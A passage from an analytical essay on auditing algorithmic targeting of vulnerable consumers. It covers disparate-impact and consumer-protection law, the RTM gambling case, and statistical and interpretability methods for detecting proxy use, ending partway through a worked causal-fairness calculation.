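The American counterpart of that route has become less secure. In April 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that told federal agencies to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible and to give enforcing it low priority. In December 2025 the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its regulations under Title VI, the part of the Civil Rights Act that covers organisations receiving federal money. Only the agencies could enforce those rules, because the Supreme Court held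 in 2001 that private citizens cannot sue over disparate impact under Title VI.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau also moved in November 2025 to remove disparate impact from its credit rules, and in January 2026 the housing department proposed dropping its own disparate-impact regulations and leaving the matter to the courts. In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel issued an opinion questioning whether disparate-impact liability under Title VII is constitutional. Kim and Eisler (2026), in *Disparate (Algorithmic) Advantage*, point out that a later administration can reverse such an opinion. Title VII remains in force and explicitly covers disparate impact, and workers can still sue under it.

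Derek Mobley, who is Black, over forty and disabled, applied for more than 100 jobs through the screening platform of Workday, a maker of personnel software, and got none of them. Some of the rejections arrived in the middle of the night. In 2024 a federal court in California dismissed his claim of intentional discrimination but let his disparate-impact claims go ahead, on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent. In May 2025 the court allowed other applicants to join a nationwide action over age discrimination and described Workday's recommendation system as a "unified policy". It has not yet decided whether the system discriminates.

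Kim and Eisler take the "unified policy" ruling as evidence that civil rights law can cope with algorithms, contrary to the common view. In *Wal-Mart v. Dukes* (2011), about 1.5 million women could not sue jointly over pay and promotion because thousands of managers had made their own decisions and the women could not point to a common practice. A program, by contrast, is a common practice because it applies the same criteria to everybody. An expert can also rerun it with altered inputs, remove a feature or substitute another model to see whether a less exclusionary alternative exists. A claimant doesn't have to understand how the program works, because disparate impact concerns results. Even language models with some randomness in their answers produce stable patterns over many cases. Kim and Eisler cite a study that had such models evaluate about 361,000 résumés and found consistent racial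 and gender disparities.

Kim and Eisler argue that few claims succeed because victims lack information. Applicants often don't know that a program has assessed them, and they see only their own result. Kim and Eisler would let testers send invented applications to a system and then sue, require firms to report outcomes by protected group, and give regulators the right to demand aggregate results. The Justice Department's 2022 settlement with Meta over housing advertisements shows that regulators can take action against such systems when they have evidence.

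*Mobley* also supports their diagnosis. In May 2026 the court refused to give Mobley the results of Workday's own bias tests, because it accepted that the company's lawyers had selected the data to give legal advice. Claimants may still be able to get the underlying data. Swisher reports that law firms now advise companies to have lawyers direct their bias testing so that it stays confidential.

Swisher is less confident than Kim and Eisler about existing law and proposes a numerical threshold. Claimants often struggle to say which of a hundred features causes a disparity, so the proposed test looks only at the system's output. It uses mutual information, which measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another:

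```
I(X;Y) = Σ p(x,y) × log2[ p(x,y) / (p(x) × p(y)) ]
```

The sum covers every combination of trait and output. Swisher imagines a program that recommends 400 of 500 white applicants and 100 of 500 Black applicants. Its recommendations carry about 0.278 bits of information about race, on a scale from 0 for none to 1 for complete knowledge. If the legal ceiling were 0.1 bits, the program would be presumptively discriminatory, and whoever used it would have to justify it. The idea resembles the four-fifths rule in American employment guidelines, which treats a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate as evidence of disparate impact. Swisher also suggests dividing the information by the total uncertainty about the trait, so that one ceiling, such as 10%, could apply to groups of different sizes.

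The same calculation for the loan example, with vulnerability as the trait, gives these results:

| How the lender chooses 200 people | Vulnerable people chosen | Mutual information | Share of total uncertainty | Q, no allowed factors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original flag | 160 | 0.348 bits | 48% | 28.8 |
| Weaker flag | 80 | 0.040 bits | 6% | 9.6 |
| At random | 40 | 0 | 0% | 0 |

The original flag is far above both ceilings. The weaker flag, which marks 40% of vulnerable customers and 15% of the others, is well below both, yet it preserves a third of the gain. When an association is weak, mutual information shrinks roughly with the square of the association, while the lender's gain shrinks only in proportion to it. A threshold that looks strict can therefore let through a system that profits considerably from vulnerability. Swisher's ceilings are illustrations, and a regulator could set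 them lower, but they would then also catch many systems with a slight and harmless association.

Mutual information also doesn't show why the association exists. The threshold tests for selection, not for reliance or harm. In Prince and Schwarcz's insurance example, the insurer could fail the test over race, an association they consider fortuitous, as well as over genes. A programme that finds people at risk of homelessness in order to help them would score high too, so the test depends heavily on Swisher's condition that the classification lead to bad outcomes.

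### How far discrimination law reaches vulnerable people

Most people who are vulnerable cannot bring these discrimination claims on that ground. Some have a protected trait that overlaps with their vulnerability. For example, severe depression can count as a disability, and American credit law protects people whose income comes from public assistance. But the Americans with Disabilities Act expressly excludes compulsive gambling, and no discrimination statute protects people because they briefly panicked about rent.

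Disparate impact is also hard to apply to a trait that comes and goes. The test compares how a practice affects people with and without a trait, which is easy to picture for sex or race. But a customer with bipolar disorder may be well on Monday and manic on Friday. An auditor could compare offers sent during manic episodes with offers sent at other times, but courts have little experience applying discrimination law to a person who keeps changing groups.

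Kim and Eisler's remedies are less effective here for the same reason. An auditor who wants to know whether a program rejects Black applicants can obtain or estimate their race and compare the results. Swisher argues that the mutual-information test needs no extra data, because firms can use the data they train and validate the model on. Neither approach works for the lender, whose data has no column for vulnerability. A tester could invent two customers who differ only in late-night activity and would find that only one gets the offer. This would show that the program uses the late-night flag, but not whether the flag picks out vulnerable people or why they respond.

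Another problem is that discrimination cases are usually about someone who was refused a job, a home or a loan, whereas this lender makes vulnerable people more offers. American courts have also recognised reverse redlining, in which a lender aims unfair loans at Black neighbourhoods that other lenders had refused to serve. Claimants generally have to show both that the terms were unfair and that the lender concentrated on a protected group. Requiring proof of unfair terms seems sensible for vulnerable borrowers too, because otherwise a cheap emergency loan would look as suspicious as a ruinous one. But it means that an auditor who relies on discrimination law still has to show harm.

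Prince and Schwarcz's question about where a proxy gets its usefulness carries over best to vulnerability. It can be asked about any trait, protected or not, and it does not require the almost perfect link between proxy and trait that inherent direct discrimination does. Making it a legal rule for vulnerable people would take a statute, or a court willing to read it into existing laws against exploitation.

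### Laws that name vulnerability

Several such laws exist. They differ in whom they protect and in what a regulator or claimant has to prove:

| Rule | Whose vulnerability counts | Intention or effect | Harm | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 5(1)(b) | People vulnerable through age, disability or a specific social or economic situation | Either is enough | Significant harm that has occurred or is reasonably likely | Applies since February 2025 |
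| EU unfair commercial practices, vulnerable groups | A clearly identifiable group, vulnerable through infirmity, age or credulity | Likely effect that the trader could foresee | A distorted decision, with no need to show loss | In force |
| EU aggressive practices, exploited misfortune | Anyone in a misfortune grave enough to impair judgement | The trader must know and use it | A decision the consumer would not otherwise have taken, or the likelihood of one | In force |
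| US ban on abusive financial practices | Anyone unable to protect their own interests in choosing or using a financial product | Unreasonable advantage, with no mention of intention | None named in the statute | In force, with federal guidance withdrawn |

The AI Act comes closest to the subject of this audit because it forbids AI systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities. Violations carry fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. The ban applies only if the system's objective or effect is to materially distort a person's behaviour, so a firm cannot defend itself by saying it never intended the distortion. The Act's preamble confirms that the ban can apply even if nobody intended the harm. The European Commission's guidelines of February 2025, which do not bind the courts, give an example very similar to the lender, in which a predictive algorithm targets people in poor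 postcodes and dire financial situations with advertisements for predatory financial products.

Several parts of the provision would still be hard to prove. The vulnerability must come from one of the listed sources. Under the guidelines, some temporary situations count, such as being deeply in debt, but loneliness or a grievance does not, because it is not specific enough to a person's social or economic position. A lonely customer would have to rely on the neighbouring ban on manipulative and deceptive techniques. "Distortion" is even harder to prove, because a strong response to the offer is not enough. The regulator would need evidence that the offer impaired people's judgement, for instance from a trial with a waiting period. It would also have to show that the loans did significant harm or probably would. Under the preamble, small harms can add up over time, but a slightly overpriced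 loan might not qualify.

Under the EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive (2005), a trader distorts a consumer's behaviour by appreciably impairing the consumer's ability to make an informed decision, and so causing a decision the consumer would not have made otherwise. The change in the decision is a treatment effect, but it counts as distortion only if the trader caused it through that impairment. Courts normally judge a practice by its effect on an average consumer. If it is likely to distort only the behaviour of a vulnerable group, and the trader could reasonably foresee this, they judge it by its effect on an average member of that group.

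This scheme is hard to apply to an optimizer because the group must be "clearly identifiable" and the lender has never identified it. The Commission's 2021 guidance says that vulnerability can depend on the situation, so the listed causes are not exhaustive. In April 2025, Britain replaced its version of the directive with a statute that adds consumers' circumstances to the list. The directive's rule on exploiting misfortune covers even temporary states such as grief, but it requires the trader to be aware of them. If a program sends an offer at three in the morning because people buy more then, that does not make anyone at the firm aware of the customer's state.

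The American rule avoids most of these difficulties within its narrow field. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 forbids financial firms to take unreasonable advantage of "the inability of the consumer to protect the interests of the consumer". This wording is very close to the definition of vulnerability that suits an audit, because it does not list groups and can cover a state that lasts an hour. The statute also forbids firms to take unreasonable advantage of a consumer's reasonable reliance on them or lack of understanding. In a 2023 policy statement, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau explained that a claim of abusiveness, unlike a claim under the older ban on unfair practices, requires no proof of substantial injury. The bureau withdrew that statement in May 2025, but the statute has not changed, and state authorities can also enforce it.

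The question is then what makes an advantage unreasonable. That 160 of the lender's 200 offers go to vulnerable people does not establish this. Q is better evidence because it measures how much the lender gains from selecting them. A court would probably also consider the price of the loan and how hard the firm pressed people to sign. A rule that does not require intention or injury is easier to satisfy, but it gives the auditor little guidance on how to distinguish unreasonable advantage from ordinary salesmanship.

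### The gambler who agreed to marketing

An English case shows how courts handle these questions when a company's models are involved. RTM, a problem gambler whom the courts anonymised, used Sky Betting and Gaming between 2017 and 2019. The company placed cookies on his devices, processed his data and sent him targeted marketing. According to Decision Marketing's *High Court rules against ‘parasitic’ online ad profiling*, some of the company's models flagged "abnormally high activity customers" for better offers, and others predicted which bingo players would take up side games. Heavy activity may mean that a customer is enthusiastic and rich, but it may also be a sign of addiction.

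RTM sued under data protection law, arguing that he had never validly consented, and in January 2025 the High Court agreed. The judge held that his gambling condition had impaired his autonomy so much that his consent was not freely given, even though he had taken deliberate steps to give it. She therefore found all of the company's contested activities unlawful. Bailiwick Express' *Alderney linked company used parasitic practices to exploit problem gambler* reported that she called the company's profiling "parasitic".

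In April 2026, the Court of Appeal overturned that judgment on liability in *RTM v Bonne Terre Ltd* and made the test of consent objective. A firm must show that the customer took a clear action signifying agreement, and that this agreement was freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous. It does not have to prove what was in the customer's mind, and whether the customer was vulnerable is irrelevant. The court rejected an exception, suggested by both the company and the Information Commissioner, for firms that knew or should have known of a customer's gambling problem. It also held that the trial judge was wrong to treat the profiling as necessarily unlawful.

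Vulnerability may still matter under data protection law's separate requirement that firms process data fairly. Lewis Silkin's *Consent is objective not subjective* (2026), a law firm's account of the judgment, notes a remark by Lord Justice Warby that did not form part of the decision. He suggested that it might be unfair to process the data of somebody whose ability to choose was compromised, if the firm "knew or should have known" about it. RTM's claims about unfair processing remain undecided, and the Court of Appeal sent the case back to the High Court. In September 2026 RTM received permission for part of a further appeal, according to the UK Supreme Court's case page for *Hestview Limited and another (Respondents) v RTM (Appellant)* (2026). The issues he raised include whether consent has a subjective element, so the objective test is the law for now but may not survive.

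To recover his losses, RTM would also have to show that the marketing made him gamble more than he would have without it. Nobody can observe a treatment effect for one person, but group evidence can sometimes support a conclusion about an individual. In the lender's trial, 30% of vulnerable customers took the loan with an offer and 5% without. If the trial is sound, at least 25 of every 30 vulnerable customers who borrowed after an offer did so because of it, since at most 5 would have borrowed anyway. That is well above the English civil standard of more likely than not. For customers who are not vulnerable, the same calculation gives a minimum of only 1 in 6. However, judges have been wary of deciding one person's case from group figures, and a gambling company that never withheld its marketing at random will have no such figures.

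Claims that depend on what a firm knew face a further obstacle. In November 2026 the High Court dismissed a negligence claim against the operator of the betting site Betfair by the family of Luke Ashton, a gambler who died by suicide. *High Court Dismisses Ashton Negligence Claim Against Betfair* (Tupikova, 2026) reports that the court refused to turn the gambling regulator's code into a duty of care. *Ashton suicide ruling narrows route to negligence claims against gambling operators* (Evans, 2026) describes the ruling as narrowing when an operator counts as having known about a customer's disorder. The ruling does not decide RTM's fairness claim, because negligence and data protection are separate areas of law, but both raise the question of what a company knows when its software reacts to signs of addiction that no employee has looked at.

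An audit can change the answer, because once the lender learns from it that 80% of its flagged customers are vulnerable, it can hardly claim ignorance and will find it harder to argue that the effect was unforeseeable. Audits are therefore useful to claimants, and firms have a reason to avoid them or to run them through lawyers, as American employers are now doing. Under laws that rely on effect, such as the AI Act's ban, a firm does not gain this advantage from ignorance, though a regulator still has to find the effect without the firm's help.

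## Testing whether a model can infer vulnerability and whether it uses the inference

To find such an effect in the lender's model, an auditor has to establish two things. The available data must reveal something about who is vulnerable (proxy capacity), and the model's choices must depend on it (proxy use). Strümke and colleagues divide the task into four questions, which call for different kinds of access:

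| Question about the model | How to test it | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Do its data contain enough information about the vulnerability? | Measure how well the features predict vulnerability | Input data |
| Does it treat vulnerable people differently? | Compare its scores for vulnerable people and others, or compare it with a model trained to detect vulnerability | Answers to queries |
| Does it give much weight to features associated with vulnerability? | Change the inputs, or estimate each feature's importance | Answers to queries |
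| Has it formed an internal representation of vulnerability? | Try to read vulnerability from its internal activations | The model itself |

Most of these tests also need a sample of people whose vulnerability the auditor already knows.

### Measuring capacity from the data

An auditor can calculate mutual information, the measure behind Swisher's proposed legal threshold, from a table of features and labels. Weerts and colleagues did this for the Adult dataset, which describes 48,842 people from the 1994 US census. The strongest candidate proxies were relationship (a person's relation to the householder) for sex, with a score of 0.271, and native country for race, with a score of 0.094.

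The counts for relationship look alarming, although neither score does. The dataset lists 19,715 men and 1 woman as husbands, and 2,328 women and 3 men as wives, so either word identifies a person's sex almost perfectly. But people living outside a family include 6,713 men and 5,870 women, and that category reveals very little. Mutual information averages over everybody, so the uninformative categories lower the score. The score of 0.271 is about 0.39 bits, the unit used in the loan example, or 43% of the uncertainty about sex. The lender's flag scores higher because it removes 48% of the uncertainty about vulnerability, yet it is wrong about one in five of the people it marks, while "husband" and "wife" are wrong about 4 people in 22,047.

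A rare value adds little to such an average, even if it reveals a lot about the few people who have it. In *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, Sharma (2026) simulated a group that makes up 20% of the population and a value that occurs in 1% of records. Even when about 92% of the people with that value belonged to the group, mutual information was only 0.014. The records that reveal the most about vulnerability may be just as rare. For instance, few of a lender's customers will have joined a scheme that bars them from gambling sites, but a record of joining reveals a lot about those who have.

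Sharma's own test looks for the most revealing region of a feature. A region can be a single value, such as "husband", or a range, such as the top tenth of incomes. The test flags the feature if the group's share of the people in some region is at least

```
T = Bπ / (1 − π + Bπ)
```

Here π is the group's share of the whole population. B is a Bayes factor, chosen by the auditor, that sets how many times more common the region's values must be among group members than among other people. Sharma fixes B because a fixed membership share would make proxies for rare groups nearly impossible to catch. Requiring 95% membership amounts to a Bayes factor of 19 for a group that is half the population, but about 614 for a group that is 3% of it.

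In the loan example π is 0.2. The flag marks 80% of the vulnerable customers and 5% of the others, so its Bayes factor is 0.80/0.05 = 16, and 80% of the people it marks are vulnerable. If the auditor requires a Bayes factor of 16, T is (16 × 0.2)/(0.8 + 16 × 0.2) = 0.80, and the flag just fails the test. Sharma's simulations use 19, which raises T to 0.826, so the flag passes. Sharma also recommends allowing for chance by using a lower confidence bound on the share of marked people who are vulnerable, which makes the test more lenient. If 160 of 200 marked people are vulnerable, that bound is about 75%, and the flag would pass whenever the required Bayes factor was above about 12.

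No legal rule or statistical principle settles what B should be. Sharma lets the firm choose and suggests using features that reviewers already accept, such as credit scores, as a reference point. Sharma works for Upstart, a lending marketplace that funded the research and has patents pending on the methods, though this is no reason to distrust the formula. A lender that chooses B after looking at its own features can clear whichever ones it likes, so it would be better for a regulator to fix B in advance.

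Even a well-chosen B would not show how much a lender gains from a feature. The table below adds the weaker flag from earlier sections and a hypothetical rare record that marks 10 customers, 9 of them vulnerable. A lender using the rare record makes offers to those 10 customers and distributes the other 190 at random.

| Feature | Share vulnerable | Bayes factor | Result when B = 19 | Extra purchases compared with random offers |
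|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original flag | 80% | 16 | Passes | 28.8 |
| Weaker flag | 40% | 2.7 | Passes | 9.6 |
| Rare record | 90% | 36 | Caught | 1.4 |

The test catches only the feature that earns the lender least, assuming the auditor has seen enough of the rare records to rule out chance. It is useful for finding features that would reveal a particular person's vulnerability, but not for ranking features by how much exploitation they allow.

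It also examines one feature at a time, so it can miss proxies that arise only in combination. To find those, Weerts and colleagues suggest training a model to predict the trait from all the features together. This model should be the same type as the one in use, so that it can pick up the same kinds of pattern. If the auditor then searches many combinations and subgroups, some will seem to predict the trait by chance, so any finding should be checked on fresh data.

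Sharma proposes adjusting a proxy instead of removing it, so that it reveals less about the group but still helps prediction. In simulations with strongly predictive proxies, the adjusted features kept 68% to 90% of the originals' gain in accuracy. This may suit a credit model in which a feature carries other useful information. It would not help with the lender's flag, which predicts a stronger response only because it tracks vulnerability, so any adjusted version that still increased sales would do so by identifying vulnerable people.

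### Testing use through queries

With black-box access, an auditor can submit any input and see the output, but cannot see how the model produced it. Cen and Alur argue in *AI Auditing and the Access Question* that this kind of audit works better on software than on people. Recruiters who know they are being audited can behave differently during the audit, and testing them takes a lot of their time. A model can process thousands of invented cases cheaply, and its answers show how it would act in practice, provided the firm has supplied the version it uses. Such an audit keeps the firm's code secret, but it cannot establish what the developers intended.

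Strümke and colleagues propose giving an advertising model the records of people with poor impulse control and of a comparison group. If the model picks out significantly more of the first group as likely buyers, they conclude that it is probably exploiting knowledge of their poor impulse control. This conclusion is too strong because the model may be responding to something else that is more common in that group, such as low income. The result supports only the claim that the model disproportionately selects people with poor impulse control.

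Their alternative is to train a separate model, called model C, to detect the vulnerability and then check whether the suspect model picks the same people. The two models need not use the same features. Agreement between them is hard to interpret because model C makes its own mistakes. Suppose an auditor trained it on the first lender's customers and it learned to rely on late-night activity. Applied to the second lender, whose flagged customers need credit, it would label all 200 of them vulnerable and agree perfectly with the lender's list, although only about 40 of them are. The risk is realistic. A 2019 study by Ernala and others, which Strümke and colleagues cite, found that models trained on online signs of mental illness instead of clinical diagnoses transferred poorly to other people.

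An auditor can test more directly whether a model uses a feature by changing that feature and watching the output. If the auditor switches the late-night flag from yes to no, the offer disappears for all 200 recipients, so the lender's model uses the flag. The test is harder when a trait is spread over many inputs, as skin colour is in a photograph. A saliency map shows which pixels would change a prediction most if someone altered them slightly. Weerts and colleagues point out that it does not show whether the model is reacting to skin colour or to something else about the face. To find out, the auditor would need photographs that differ only in skin colour.

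An auditor can give a language model the same question while varying what the prompt says about the user. *DAIQ* (2025), an audit of what language models infer about people from their questions alone, compares GPT-4.1's ordinary answers with its answers for a male user and a female user. It also notes that once a model states its guess about a user, other software may store the guess and act on it, creating a profile the user cannot see or correct.

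Feature attribution methods, such as SHAP and LIME, estimate how much each feature contributed to a prediction. A psychologist can then judge whether the important features are known signs of a vulnerability. The estimates can mislead when features are correlated. Suppose the lender's records had a second column that always matched the flag. A model that used the flag and a model that used the duplicate would make the same offers to every real customer, but changing the flag would affect only the first model's offers. A model that averaged ten such columns would give each a tenth of the weight, and an auditor who read only the top-ranked features might not notice late-night activity.

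*On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions* (Sonna and Grastien, 2025) proves a related result. If known facts about real people allow someone to infer a protected trait from another feature, two models can agree about every real person even though only one of them ever changes its decision when the trait changes. In the German credit data the paper uses, no woman is both single and borrowing for a car. In its example, a model approves an invented applicant, Yahya, for reasons that include being single and borrowing for a car. The reasons do not mention gender, but they can only apply to a man. Sonna and Grastien therefore count an explanation as a factor in proxy discrimination if all the real people it fits share the same protected trait. That definition is too strict for vulnerability, because 40 of the lender's flagged customers are not vulnerable, so the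 explanation "active late at night" would not qualify.

### Searching the program for a proxy

Changing the inputs shows which columns a program responds to, and a capacity test shows what those columns reveal. Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues (2017), in *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems*, combine the two in a single search, for which they need the program's code. They split the program into an intermediate computation, p1, and the remainder, p2, which takes the result of p1 as an input. They repeat this for every expression in the program and calculate two numbers each time:

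```
association = I(X;Z) / H(X,Z)
influence   = P( p2(x, p1(x)) ≠ p2(x, p1(x′)) )
```

In the first line, X is the result of p1, Z is the protected trait, I is their mutual information and H is the total uncertainty about the pair. A perfect proxy has an association of 1. Dividing by H lowers the score of a computation that carries a lot of other information, such as a full postcode. Without this correction, almost every model with many inputs would fail the test, because the inputs together usually reveal the trait. Influence is the probability that a decision about one random person, x, would change if p1 gave its result for another random person, x′. A program uses a proxy if the association and influence of some p1 both exceed chosen thresholds.

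In the lender's program, p1 is the flag and p2 sends an offer when the flag is set. The association with vulnerability is 0.348/1.096, or 0.32. The influence is the chance that two random customers have different flags, which is 2 × 0.2 × 0.8, coincidentally also 0.32. The influence is the same at the second lender, but the association with vulnerability is zero. An auditor who has labels can therefore use the search to tell the two lenders apart, but not to learn why flagged customers respond.

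Datta and colleagues removed gender from the Adult dataset and trained a decision tree to predict income, as a bank might do to decide on loans. The tree's first split used the relationship column, which was strongly associated with gender and had a large influence on the result. In a model trained on Japanese credit data, the most suspicious step was a check for joblessness, which was slightly associated with gender. They note that a lender might have a legitimate reason to consider joblessness, and their method leaves people to decide whether its use is justified. An auditor would also have to decide which factors a model may use.

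The search can find proxies that don't show up in the program's final decisions. Datta and colleagues imagine a bank that accepts keen applicants from mostly white postcodes and rejects keen applicants from mostly Black ones, and does the opposite with people who have shown little interest in a loan. If half of each group is keen, the acceptance rates are equal. But the postcode step still predicts race, and the decision depends on that step.

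The lender could hide its reliance on vulnerability in the same way. Suppose that half of each group opens its emails and that offers affect only those people, raising purchase rates by 50 points among vulnerable customers (which keeps that group's average at 25) and by 2 points among others. The lender sends 40 offers to flagged customers who open emails and 160 to unflagged customers who do not. These offers reach 40 vulnerable people and 160 others, exactly as random offers would on average. Yet the lender gets about 16 extra purchases, nearly all from 32 vulnerable people, compared with 11.6 from random offers. Searching the program would reveal the flag, but comparing selection rates or computing the audit quantity Q would not reveal the targeting, because the rule treats both groups at equal rates.

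Datta and colleagues also prove that the search cannot rely on inputs and outputs alone. They list four reasonable conditions for a definition of proxy use:

- A program that is sensitive to the trait itself uses it.
- Replacing the trait with a perfect predictor of it does not end the use.
- Adding an input that the program ignores makes no difference.
- A program whose inputs are unrelated to the trait does not use it.

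No definition based only on what the program outputs for each input can satisfy all four requirements, because a proxy's effect may cancel out elsewhere in the program. Their definition therefore depends on the program's code, which a firm could rewrite to avoid detection. They assume that the firm cooperates. The search can also miss many weak proxies that matter only in combination, and it is impractical for deep neural networks, which would be enormous if written out as expressions.

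### Reading and changing a network's representations

An auditor can look for vulnerability in a neural network's activations, the numbers that each layer passes to the next. To build a concept probe, the auditor runs the network on records of people with and without the vulnerability, collects the activations and trains a simple classifier to tell the two groups apart. Strümke and colleagues suggest that if the probe succeeds on a late layer, or throughout the network, the auditor can assume that the network uses the concept.

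A successful probe shows that a network contains information about vulnerability, but not that the network uses it. Suppose the last layer before the output holds two numbers, the late-night flag and the age of the account, and the network computes its score by multiplying the flag by 0 and the age by 3. A probe can recover vulnerability from the flag as accurately as the flag predicts it, but changing the flag never changes the score. Networks may carry along information from their input that they never use.

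It may not even show that the network has worked anything out. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, recommends comparing every probe score with a floor, which is how well simple features of the input predict the trait, and a ceiling, which is how well the full input can predict it:

```
share recovered = (probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)
```

If the floor is 0.5 and the ceiling 0.7, a probe score of 0.6 means that the network's activations capture half of what the simple features leave out. If the floor is already 0.6, the same score is no evidence that the network infers anything more. Garg also re-examined four influential probing studies of language models, including one about users' demographics. Some of their claims held up against a floor calculated from the input text alone, but the text largely explained others. An auditor who probed for distress would need the same comparison,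 since distressed people often use words that express distress.

To test whether a model uses an inference about a user, the auditor has to change the model's representation of it, keep the input the same and see whether the output changes. Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026) do this with language models in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*. They have a model read a conversation and answer multiple-choice questions about the user, and treat the answers as the model's beliefs. They then compress the model's activations into 128 numbers and insert these into a second copy that has not seen the conversation, training the compression and the insertion until the copy gives the same answers as the original. To make the model treat a man as a woman, for example, they add the average difference between the numbers for users it takes to be women and those for users it takes to be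 men.

In Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, this changed 78% of the answers about the targeted attribute, compared with 21% for a similar change to the raw activations and 13% for a random change. So these numbers affect what the model states about a user, which no probe could show. The result does not show that the model would treat the user differently when selling something. To test that, an auditor would have to raise the model's estimate of a user's distress, keep the conversation the same and count how often the model pushed a product. The method would also need to be more precise, because Holmov and colleagues' changes altered an average of 37% of the answers about other attributes. If the model pushed harder after such a change, the cause might be a different estimate of the user's income rather than of their distress.

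Other work suggests that a model's activations contain the relevant information to test. In *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained decoders to extract a model's beliefs about its user from its activations. They give the example of a model that infers that a user is paranoid and then reinforces the user's fears. The decoders worked better than questioning the model directly, and they predicted how its behaviour changed after targeted edits to its internals. Passing states can also be detected. *Decoding Emotion in the Deep* (2025) reports that the emotion in a user's prompt remains detectable in the activations while the model generates hundreds more tokens (fragments of words).

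However, some of the best probe results come from artificial conversations. In *Reading Between the Prompts* (2025), probes identified users' demographic groups with 100% accuracy from short introductions that researchers had written to contain demographic cues. Holmov and colleagues trained probes in a similar way, and these scored about 0.98 on stated cues but about 0.4 on natural conversations. Probes trained on natural conversations scored about 0.7 on them. Vulnerable people seldom announce their condition in a standard sentence, so an auditor should rely on the scores from natural conversations.

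The model's estimate of a user can also be wrong. *Auditing Support Strategies in LLMs through Grounded Multi-Turn Social Simulation* (2026) used probes to track how distressed a model takes a user to be, and found that the estimates were higher than human judgements. An auditor testing whether the model uses its estimate should measure the estimate itself, because that is what could drive the model's behaviour. To test the selection claim, the auditor needs to know who is really distressed, since a chatbot that pressed everyone it classed as distressed would also press many people who were not.

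### Whether to collect data on vulnerable people

Most of these tests require labels that nobody has, and creating them is risky. Strümke and colleagues consider collecting labelled data on vulnerable people too dangerous to justify the likely benefit. In the loan example, a list of the vulnerable customers would raise the lender's extra purchases from 40.4 to 50. An auditor's dataset is the list an exploitative lender would want, and model C could produce one for people who never took part in the audit.

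But Strümke and colleagues also defend developing models like C, if the right people control them. They argue that models which identify vulnerable people by accident or in secret pose a far greater risk than models built to expose such identification. They do not want platforms to ask users about their mental health, and they think only regulators can demand access to commercial models. Datta and colleagues are more willing to use sensitive data. They think privacy depends on why someone uses information as well as what the information is, so an auditor may infer a sensitive trait to prevent its misuse. They compare this with search engines that infer suicide risk to show sources of help. Their argument justifies the auditor's use of the data, but the data could still leak or be used later for another purpose.

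Strümke and colleagues suggest synthetic data as a solution. An auditor could invent customers from psychological descriptions of a condition, without risking anyone's privacy. The auditor could use them to test whether a model reacts to irregular sleep or impulsive spending, but not whether those signs identify vulnerable people among the lender's real customers. The auditor would have built that connection into the data, and the invented customers would fit both lenders equally well.

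A small sample of real people would be more informative. If a clinician assessed just 50 flagged volunteers at each of the two lenders, the difference between the lenders would be far too large to be chance. A weaker or rarer proxy would need more volunteers, and people in a crisis may be the least likely to come forward. The auditor could hold the assessments, run the lender's model on the volunteers' records without sending the lender any labels, and delete the labels afterwards. Collecting this data seems justified to test a system that may already be finding vulnerable people among all its customers. The test would not justify keeping a permanent register of vulnerable people or releasing a model C that firms could download.

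## Path-specific causal fairness

An auditor who has assessed a sample of customers can easily calculate how much more often the vulnerable ones get offers, but explaining the gap is harder. A standard may let a lender consider debt but not signs of distress, and vulnerable people may get more offers for both reasons. Path-specific causal fairness treats vulnerability as the cause and the offer as the outcome, and measures how much of the effect runs along paths in the causal graph that the standard forbids. Researchers developed it for race and gender, but the mathematics works for any trait. It bears mainly on the selection claim, because the outcome it measures is who gets an offer, not who buys or suffers.

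### Allowed and forbidden routes

In 1973 the University of California, Berkeley, admitted 44% of the men who applied for graduate study and 34% of the women. Within departments the rates were about the same (Makhlouf, Zhioua and Palamidessi, 2020, *Survey on Causal-based Machine Learning Fairness Notions*). Women had applied more often to departments that rejected most applicants. Gender therefore influenced admission through the choice of department, a route that many writers on fairness accept.

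Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2017), in *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*, call the choice of department a resolving variable, meaning one that the trait influences in a way we accept as non-discriminatory. An allowed factor such as debt has this role in the loan example. They give two definitions of discrimination:

- **Unresolved discrimination** exists if some route from the trait to the decision does not pass through a resolving variable.
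- **Proxy discrimination** exists if setting a proxy to a different value would change the distribution of decisions. In symbols, P(decision | do(proxy = p)) differs from P(decision | do(proxy = p′)), where "do" means that somebody sets the value instead of merely observing it.

Kilbertus and colleagues call the first definition sceptical, because it forbids every route that nobody has justified, and the second benevolent, because it permits every route that avoids a named proxy. Unlike Prince and Schwarcz's legal definition, neither depends on why the feature is useful to the firm.

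Suppose that the lender drops its limit of 200 offers and its program now sends each customer an offer with probability

```
0.1 + 0.6 × flag + 0.2 × debt
```

where each variable is 1 for yes and 0 for no. As before, vulnerability raises the chance of the late-night flag from 0.05 to 0.8. It also raises the chance of high debt from 0.3 to 0.6. The standard allows debt and forbids the flag:

```
vulnerability --> late-night flag --> offer     (forbidden)
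vulnerability --> high debt ------> offer       (allowed)
```

The lender fails both tests because the upper route bypasses debt and setting the flag from 0 to 1 raises the chance of an offer by 0.6. But the definitions only give a yes or no, and an auditor will usually want to know how much of the gap each route produces.

### Calculating the effect along one route

A vulnerable customer gets an offer with probability 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.70. For other customers, the probability is 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.19, so the total effect of vulnerability is 0.51.

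To split this up, the auditor has to imagine vulnerability acting along one route and not the other. Let F(1) be the flag a customer would have if vulnerable and F(0) the flag the same customer would have otherwise, and define D(1) and D(0) for debt in the same way. Then S(F(1), D(0)) is the decision about a customer who has the flag of their vulnerable self and the debt of their other self. It is called a nested counterfactual because it puts the answers to two what-if questions inside a third. Writing E for the average over customers, the two path-specific effects are

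```
through the flag:  E[S(F(1), D(0))] − E[S(F(0), D(0))] = 0.64 − 0.19 = 0.45
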